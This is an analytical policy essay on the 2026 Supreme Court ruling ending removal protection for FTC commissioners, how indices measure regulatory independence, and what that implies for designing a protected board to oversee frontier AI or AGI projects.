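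On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it left the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her case continues (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

The ruling covers only the FTC, but Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that it almost certainly invalidates removal protections at other commissions, such as those for energy and product safety. The court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal.

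### The argument over accountability

Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs officials to help him use it. In his view, voters can hold the president responsible for what those officials do only if he can dismiss them. When power is used badly, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". He also argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it created the first departments and treated removal as a power the president already had.

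The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court under about 80 statutes. The majority considered all of this executive power, although the court had described it differently in 1935. If Congress could protect these commissioners from removal, Roberts saw no clear reason why it couldn't also put most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution serves other values besides accountability to the president, including continuity and impartial enforcement. She warned that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment may become servile, and pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only through impeachment. In her view, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had worked out an acceptable balance over 140 years, and judges were the people least suited to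 replace it.

She also denied that the FTC was beyond the president's control. He could choose its chair, influence its budget and dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly, and the commission's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. This fits Devins and Lewis's conclusion that independence doesn't keep policy stable on issues that divide the parties. But it also weakens the case for removal protection. If presidents could already steer commissions through appointments, the protection did little to reduce accountability, but it also gave commissions less independence than its defenders suggest.

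The majority argued that insulating an agency from the president often just makes it more subservient to Congress. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, offers some anecdotal support, describing members of Congress telling agency leaders, "You belong to us." But in the surveys used by Selin and by Devins and Lewis, executives in more independent agencies reported less influence from Congress. The surveys record only officials' impressions, and the majority's constitutional argument doesn't depend on them.

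Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the power it gave the president. Congress had let commissions write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it assumed that the president would not control them. Now he can control them and use several together. A company that survives an investigation by one commission might face a new rule from another. Congress granted these powers by simple majorities, but it might need two-thirds of both chambers to take them back, because the president would probably veto the attempt.

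### Counting the dismissals

The Partnership for Public Service published Piper's *Dismantling Independence* in 2026, before the ruling. It covers the 33 full-time federal boards and commissions and records which had removal protection, which had a party-balance rule and what had happened to their members since January 2025.

| Type of board | Number of boards | What Piper found |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | 17 | Trump dismissed, or tried to dismiss, 20 members of 12 boards |
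| Party-balance rule | 23 | Trump dismissed, or tried to dismiss, 16 Democrats on 11 boards |
| Party-balance rule | 23 | Nine boards had no members from the opposition party |

A board can have both kinds of rule, so the 20 and the 16 may include some of the same people and should not be added together. The count includes failed attempts, such as the one against Cook. The Congressional Research Service says that Trump dismissed "dozens" of protected officials, which is hard to reconcile with 20 unless it included part-time boards or used the word loosely. Piper does not separately explain how he classified difficult cases, so the exact totals are less reliable than the pattern.

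Trump targeted members at 12 of the 17 boards where the law forbade dismissal without cause, so that protection did little to deter him. Over the same period, the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats to boards with party-balance rules.

Some boards had too few members left to decide cases. The National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, each went several months without a quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum while the administration was dismissing large numbers of federal employees, who would normally have appealed to it.

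Congress designed the Consumer Product Safety Commission for five members, but it kept working with one. Trump dismissed its three Democrats in May 2025, and one of the two Republicans later resigned. The remaining commissioner, Peter Feldman, has since approved safety standards and settlements with companies.

### Scoring the Federal Trade Commission

On Gilardi's index, protection like the FTC's scores 0.67 and dismissal at will scores zero. The table sets the FTC's scores on the two dismissal items beside its membership:

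| | 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for dismissal of the chair | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Score for dismissal of other members | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Members in office | 5 | 2 | 2 on the day of the ruling |
| Members from outside the president's party | 2 | 0 | 0 on the day of the ruling |
| Dismissals since the previous date | – | 2 | None before the ruling |

The scores were the same in late 2025 as in 2024, although Trump had dismissed both of the commission's Democrats and the Supreme Court had let him do so. They fell only in June 2026, when the commission had no Democrats left.

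Even then, losing 0.67 on both items lowers the total score by only about 0.04. A coder might reasonably give the chair zero both before and after the ruling, since the president could always demote the chair to an ordinary commissioner, and then the total falls by only 0.02. The seven-year term still scores 0.80, although the president can now end it at any time. Ennser-Jedenastik's version, which uses only the items on the agency's head, would fall more, by about 11 points out of 100.

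A careless coder might miss the ruling, because a clause stays in the statute book after a court strikes it down. Westlaw's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal* (2026) still prints the section, with a red flag and a note that the court held it unconstitutional. Someone who read an unannotated copy would still give the Federal Trade Commission 0.67. The Securities and Exchange Commission scores 0.33 on dismissal at all three dates because its statute doesn't mention removal, yet it is one of the nine boards that lost all their opposition members.

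A coder who followed the case law closely could have lowered the FTC's score in May 2025, when the Supreme Court signalled in Wilcox's case that the protection would probably not survive. The score would have been more accurate, but scoring this way requires predicting how judges will rule, which few people could do consistently for a hundred agencies in 17 countries.

Measures based on departures would do little better, because turnover and political vulnerability cover only the heads of agencies. Neither Slaughter nor Bedoya was the chair, so these measures would not record their removal. Ferguson's replacement of Khan counts as a change of head soon after a change of government, but presidents may lawfully choose a new chair, so January 2025 looks like an ordinary transition.

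Counting every member would reveal more. Four of the five people who held seats in January 2025 had left by 17 November. If members left only when their seven-year terms expired, about 0.7 seats would open each year. But only two of the four were dismissed. Khan's resignation was customary, and Melissa Holyoak, a Republican, left to become interim US attorney for Utah, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025). A useful record would therefore cover all the members and include the reason each one left.

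### The protection that remains

Six weeks before the ruling, Jamison argued that the debate over dismissals is too narrow because removal protection is only one of the features that make an agency independent. Others include fixed terms, clear statutory duties, fair procedures and appeals to judges. No agency has every feature, and he thinks what matters is how well an agency's features together protect it from political pressure. Selin's results partly support him, as does the long independence of commissions that never had a removal clause.

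Sotomayor answers that several of the other features depend on removal protection. A fixed term does not secure a commissioner's job if the president can end it early, and a president can get round a party-balance rule by dismissing the other party's members. Melton and Ginsburg's study of courts found that rules on selection and removal worked only in combination, which suggests that she is right about at least some of these features. An index that scores each clause separately and adds up the scores cannot show that losing one clause weakens others.

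The FTC shows how little the party-balance rule now requires. Kelley Drye's *Mark Meador Confirmed as Newest Republican FTC Commissioner* reports that the Senate confirmed Meador, a third Republican, by 50 votes to 46 in April 2025. After Holyoak left, Trump nominated David MacNeil, the founder of a car floor mat company, as the third Republican, according to ICCFA's *Transition at the FTC Continues*. The law doesn't say when the president must fill the other two seats, and it lets the remaining commissioners use all the commission's powers while seats are vacant, according to the text in FindLaw's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal* (2024). Feinstein and Hemel's evidence that party balance forced presidents to appoint opponents comes from years when presidents filled the other party's seats and couldn't easily remove the people in them.

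Congress could make the rule matter again by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act, and no party could hold more than three seats, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. Dismissing the opposition members would then leave the commission unable to act instead of giving the president control of it.

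That would restrain a president who wants the commission to act, but not one who would be glad to see it stop. In 2025, a quorum rule harmed dismissed federal employees, who had nowhere to appeal, rather than the administration. A law imposing such rules would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The Senate can still reject nominees, though it is unlikely to reject many while the president's party controls it. Senators can also question commissioners in public, as they did at an April 2026 hearing where Democrats pressed Ferguson and Meador on whether they would enforce the law independently (transcribed in Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). An agency that cares about its reputation may want to avoid looking partisan, but nobody has yet shown that this changes its decisions when the president can dismiss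 its members.

Judges remain the strongest protection for companies facing FTC action. They can overturn a rule that Congress didn't authorise or a penalty that the evidence doesn't support, and the executive order's instructions on how to interpret the law don't bind them. Jamison would give judges more to enforce, through clearer statutes, stricter disclosure and some rules that an agency could not change for a set number of years. This could reassure investors worried about sudden changes in regulation.

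It would do less to prevent favouritism. The FTC decides which companies to investigate and which to sue, and a company it leaves alone has no reason to go to court. A commissioner who refused a president's request to drop a case against one of the president's friends could once have stayed in the job for the rest of a seven-year term.

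## What the measures imply for an AGI board

In the months around the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, several Americans proposed new bodies to oversee frontier AI (the most capable systems). None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. They differ mainly in how they deal with the president's power to dismiss an agency's leaders at will.

### Proposals for an AI regulator

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a five-member commission that could make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Sunstein thinks that in principle it should be independent, but he doubts that Congress still has the authority to make it so. The president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein accepts that nobody could enforce this promise, and it would not bind the next president. He leaves the length of members' terms open and is unsure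 whether AI companies should fund the commission.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have an ordinary government department regulate AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board to advise it on science and technology. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Since presidents can dismiss the heads of departments, each president would control these approvals.

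Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an independent AI regulator outside government. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the AI regulator's board by two or three. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the regulator. Thomas reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, support similar ideas. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

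A president could not simply dismiss the board of a private organisation. But under Thomas's plan, a government agency controlled by the president would approve the board's rules and budget, and could veto candidates for the independent seats. A court might also treat the board as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did in 2010 with an accounting regulator that was private in name. This seems more likely if Congress names the first independent members in the statute, which is one of Thomas's options.

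Industry funding has its own risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. A levy on computing providers would spread the cost beyond AI developers, but some of the largest providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

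All these proposals are mainly about overseeing companies. A board for a state-run AGI project would have to restrain the government that created it.

### Scoring a proposed statute

Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* has some of the strongest formal protections. This draft calls for an independent commission with seven members, fourteen-year terms and its own funding, like the Federal Reserve's board. The table adds some protective provisions, marked with an asterisk, so that the draft can be scored on Gilardi's index. Most of these provisions are common at American agencies. The first six items apply to both the chair and the other members.

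| Item | Provision | Score | Would it stand in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Fourteen years | 1.00 | Yes, but the president could end it early |
| Appointment | President, with the Senate's consent* | 0.75 | Yes |
| Dismissal | Only for neglect or misconduct* | 0.67 | Almost certainly not |
| Other government posts | Forbidden* | 1.00 | Yes |
| Reappointment | Not allowed* | 1.00 | Yes |
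| Independence required | Yes | 1.00 | Yes, but it would be hard to enforce |
| Average for the chair, and for the members | | 0.90 | |
| Formal statement of independence | Yes | 1.00 | Yes, but it would not prevent a dismissal |
| Duties to government and to Congress | Annual reports, for information only* | 0.67 each | Yes |
| Power to overturn decisions | Courts only* | 1.00 | Doubtful as a limit on the president |
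| Average for political relations | | 0.84 | |
| Source and control of budget | Own funding, which the commission controls | 1.00 each | Yes |
| Organisation and staffing | Commission decides* | 1.00 each | Yes |
| Competence | Commission alone* | 1.00 | Yes |
| Total: average of the five groups | | 0.93 | 0.88 without the dismissal clause |

The commission would score higher than the top regulator in Gilardi's data (0.83) even if the president could dismiss every member at will. A stricter coder might also give zero for the fourteen-year term, because the president could end it at any time, but the total would still be 0.82. Lawmakers therefore can't use the index to judge whether such a board would be protected from the president.

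Sharing its powers with a department would lower the commission's total score by another 0.15. Some sharing is likely, since Sunstein expects an AI commission to consult the secretaries of defence and state in certain cases.

Copying the Federal Reserve's structure probably would not save the dismissal clause. The Supreme Court has justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by citing its unusual history, which a new AI commission would not share.

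In Britain, no court could strike the clause down, but a government with a majority in parliament could repeal it. In EU countries, European law might offer further protection if it required the board to be independent, as it did for Hungary's data protection commissioner.

### Where the known predictors would place the board

An AGI board would be new, so by Maggetti's findings it would need both strong legal protection and several veto players to be independent in practice.

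Hanretty and Koop's estimates suggest that the country would matter more than the statute. On their scale of actual independence, where an average Western European regulator scores 1, their model gives these predictions for two invented boards:

- A board with formal independence of 0.9, close to the maximum, in a country with one veto player and a rule of law score of 0.7, would score about 0.15.
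- A board with formal independence of only 0.4, in a country with four veto players and a rule of law score of 1.5, would score about 1.21.

The United States fits this model badly. The House, the Senate and usually the president must agree to change a law, and these veto players would make the board's statute hard to repeal. But they would not protect the board's members, because the president no longer needs a new law to dismiss them. They would also make it harder for Congress to take powers back from a board that the president controlled.

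The model is most favourable to law-abiding countries governed by coalitions, such as those in northern Europe. However, companies are building the most capable AI systems mainly in the United States and China.

An AGI board would probably be less likely to get strong protection for its independence if the state ran the project. In Unan's study, telecom regulators tended to have less formal independence where the state owned the main telephone company, which fits the idea that governments are reluctant to let others control what they own.

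### The record of existing AI bodies

The United States' closest equivalent to an AI regulator is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and also tasked it with opposing foreign rules that burden American technology companies. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

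Its directors have not lasted long. Elizabeth Kelly left after about a year, in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump's inauguration. Collin Burns lost the job within days, in April 2026. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, an AI company it was in dispute with. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Arvind Raman, head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director.

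These three directors served about five months on average, which gives a turnover rate of about 2.4 a year. The highest rate Cukierman and colleagues found among central banks was 0.93. Political vulnerability is 1.00, since a director left within six months of the one change of government. Three people are too few for a reliable comparison, and Fall gave no public reason for leaving. But the report about Burns describes the kind of removal these measures are meant to detect.

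The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. ABC News cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

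Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 they renamed it and told it to concentrate on security risks and crime, not bias or free speech. Adam Beaumont has since succeeded its first director, Oliver Ilott, as interim director. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year.

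Neither body ever had formal independence. No law gives their directors a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissing them, so ministers could change the leaders, names and tasks without breaching any legal protection. Their record is therefore evidence of how governments treat AI bodies that lack legal protection, but it can't show whether such protection would have worked. Congress may yet give the American centre a firmer legal basis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a section on the centre.

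The EU has gone further in law. Its AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires every member state to appoint authorities to apply the rules, and requires those authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. But Article 70 sets no minimum term for the authorities' leaders and no limits on dismissing them, while EU data protection law includes both protections.

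Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint these authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Some countries may have chosen an authority without being listed, but it is still too early to judge whether the authorities are independent in practice. The European Commission itself supervises the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, so the national authorities are not the EU's equivalent of an AGI board.

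### How a government could put pressure on the board

The government that creates a board may choose all of its first members. Suppose a seven-member board has fourteen-year terms, with one ending every two years. The founding government's appointees would keep their majority for eight years unless some left early. If they were loyalists, strong removal protection would keep the next government from replacing them, as happened in Poland. A party-balance rule would help only in a country where parties reliably disagree about AI and the government can't dismiss the other party's members.

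Control over security clearances could be as useful to a government as the power to dismiss board members. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset. A board that tested whether an AI system could help build a biological weapon would produce such information all the time, so the government would have good reason to control who could see it. But an official could also sideline a member by refusing or withdrawing a clearance, and US courts have largely left these decisions to the executive since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The member could not read the evidence but would keep the seat and the salary, so turnover and political vulnerability would both stay at zero.

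The board would also need access to AI systems, and computing power to test them. Gilardi's index has no item on computing power. If the board depended on a government data centre, officials could delay its tests without changing its budget. They would be especially tempted to do this if the state ran the AI project being tested, because the project would want the same machines for its own work.

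Staff are another weak point. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. At that price, the American centre's budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. An ordinary civil service salary cap would make it difficult to hire any.

The effect of a staff shortage depends on what happens when the board doesn't finish its work on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. A government that wanted faster releases could therefore get them by keeping CAISI short of staff. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would instead pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is running and has clear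 rules. Underfunding that regulator at the start would prolong the pause, so a government that wanted faster releases would have a reason to fund it. A government that wanted to hold back a company it disliked would have a reason to underfund it.

Officials can also bypass the board. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model, then lifted the controls within the month. Thomas describes this approach as ad hoc and says informal negotiations ended the restrictions. Сизов cites a CNBC report that CAISI was not among the agencies named in a White House cybersecurity programme the following month. A government with its own AGI project could classify the project as a defence matter outside the board's remit, much as Hungary exempted a media merger from competition review by declaring it strategically important.

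### Would legal protection survive the stakes?

None of the regulators in the main datasets controlled anything as valuable to a government as AGI might be. Ministers who can't set electricity prices may lose some votes, but leaders who believe AGI will determine which country is most powerful have far more to lose by leaving decisions about it to a board. President Trump appears to believe something like this. Roll Call quotes him telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

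Political salience did not predict regulators' independence in Western Europe, but this is only weak evidence that governments would leave an AGI board alone. Hanretty and Koop could measure salience only crudely, and even a perfect measure would have shown only that governments interfere no more with energy regulators than with food regulators. They might still interfere more with a board that oversees a technology leaders consider decisive for national power. Egypt's takeover of its telecom regulator is evidence that political importance can lead to interference, if Unan is right that the sector's importance prompted it.

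AGI could also weaken the usual argument for credible commitment. A government that overrules its energy regulator still has to persuade investors to fund the next power plant it wants. If a government could gain a lasting advantage by overruling an AGI board once, it might care little about the damage to its reputation.

Central banks are the best evidence that high stakes don't make independence impossible. Control of interest rates is very valuable to a government before an election, yet many governments have left their central banks alone for decades. Bolhuis and colleagues classified only 13% of changes of governor in advanced economies as politically motivated. But investors quickly punish a government that attacks its central bank, and it isn't clear who would punish one that attacked an AGI board. If the public is worried about AI, the board might have more defenders than the ordinary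 regulators that Yesilkagit and colleagues consider easy targets.

Legal protection also had a modest but measurable effect on actual independence in Europe. It seemed to help most by shielding agency heads with ties to the opposition. An AGI board would probably need this kind of protection most, because a member who wants to stop a dangerous project may well be someone the current government would not have chosen.

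Protection can also make interference more visible. Nobody had to give a reason when Fall left CAISI, but a government that dismisses a board member under a for-cause clause has to state one, and the member can challenge it in court. Slaughter lost her case, but it produced a public record of what the president had done and why. There is no such record if the board gives in before the government dismisses anyone.

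The most serious risk of relying on a statute is that lawmakers will give a board more power because they expect it to be independent. Gorsuch worried that Congress had done this with the commissions that the president now controls. If an AGI board had emergency powers over every frontier developer, a president who replaced its members would control those powers. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by asking, for each power, whether they would still grant it if the president controlled the board. They would probably still include a duty to publish test results, but they might not include an unlimited power to shut down a company's models.

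### Which design features the evidence supports

Most of the statistical evidence comes from regulators in Western Europe, and nearly all of it concerns agencies that oversee companies. It also describes averages over many years, while an AGI board might make its most important decisions in its first two years. The average agency head in Hanretty and Koop's data served for more than five years, so turnover would reveal almost nothing about the board by then. Researchers would learn more by recording each time the government refused the board a clearance, computing time or permission to publish.

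With those limits, the evidence on particular features is as follows:

| Design feature | Assessment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms, with dismissal only for cause | Supported where courts uphold it | Longer tenures, and fewer early exits by heads with opposition ties |
| Exemption from executive review of decisions | Some support | Executives at exempt US agencies reported less White House influence |
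| An outside enforcer | Some support | European Commission action, or the threat of it, preceded the end of six of 14 cuts to regulators' powers |
| Party-balance rule | Supported only with removal protection | Presidents appointed opponents under it, until one president dismissed them |
| Long terms alone | Not supported | Nine-year terms helped Hungary's governing party entrench its appointees |
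| Separate funding alone | Not supported | The acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked for less money |
| Guaranteed computing power and access to models | Untested | The main datasets don't cover it |
| Security clearances decided outside the executive | Untested | The main datasets don't cover it |
| No release without the board's approval | Untested as protection against a budget squeeze | The argument rests on incentives |
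| Private board that only its own members can remove | Untested for AI | FINRA oversees stockbrokers, whose work matters less to national security |
| Presidential promise not to dismiss members | Untested | Sunstein himself calls it unenforceable |

A guarantee of computing power would have to be more specific than the right to adequate resources that Europe's data protection authorities have. A statute could reserve a fixed share for the board, such as 2% of the computing power that each developer or state project uses for training, and a court could check whether the board had received it.
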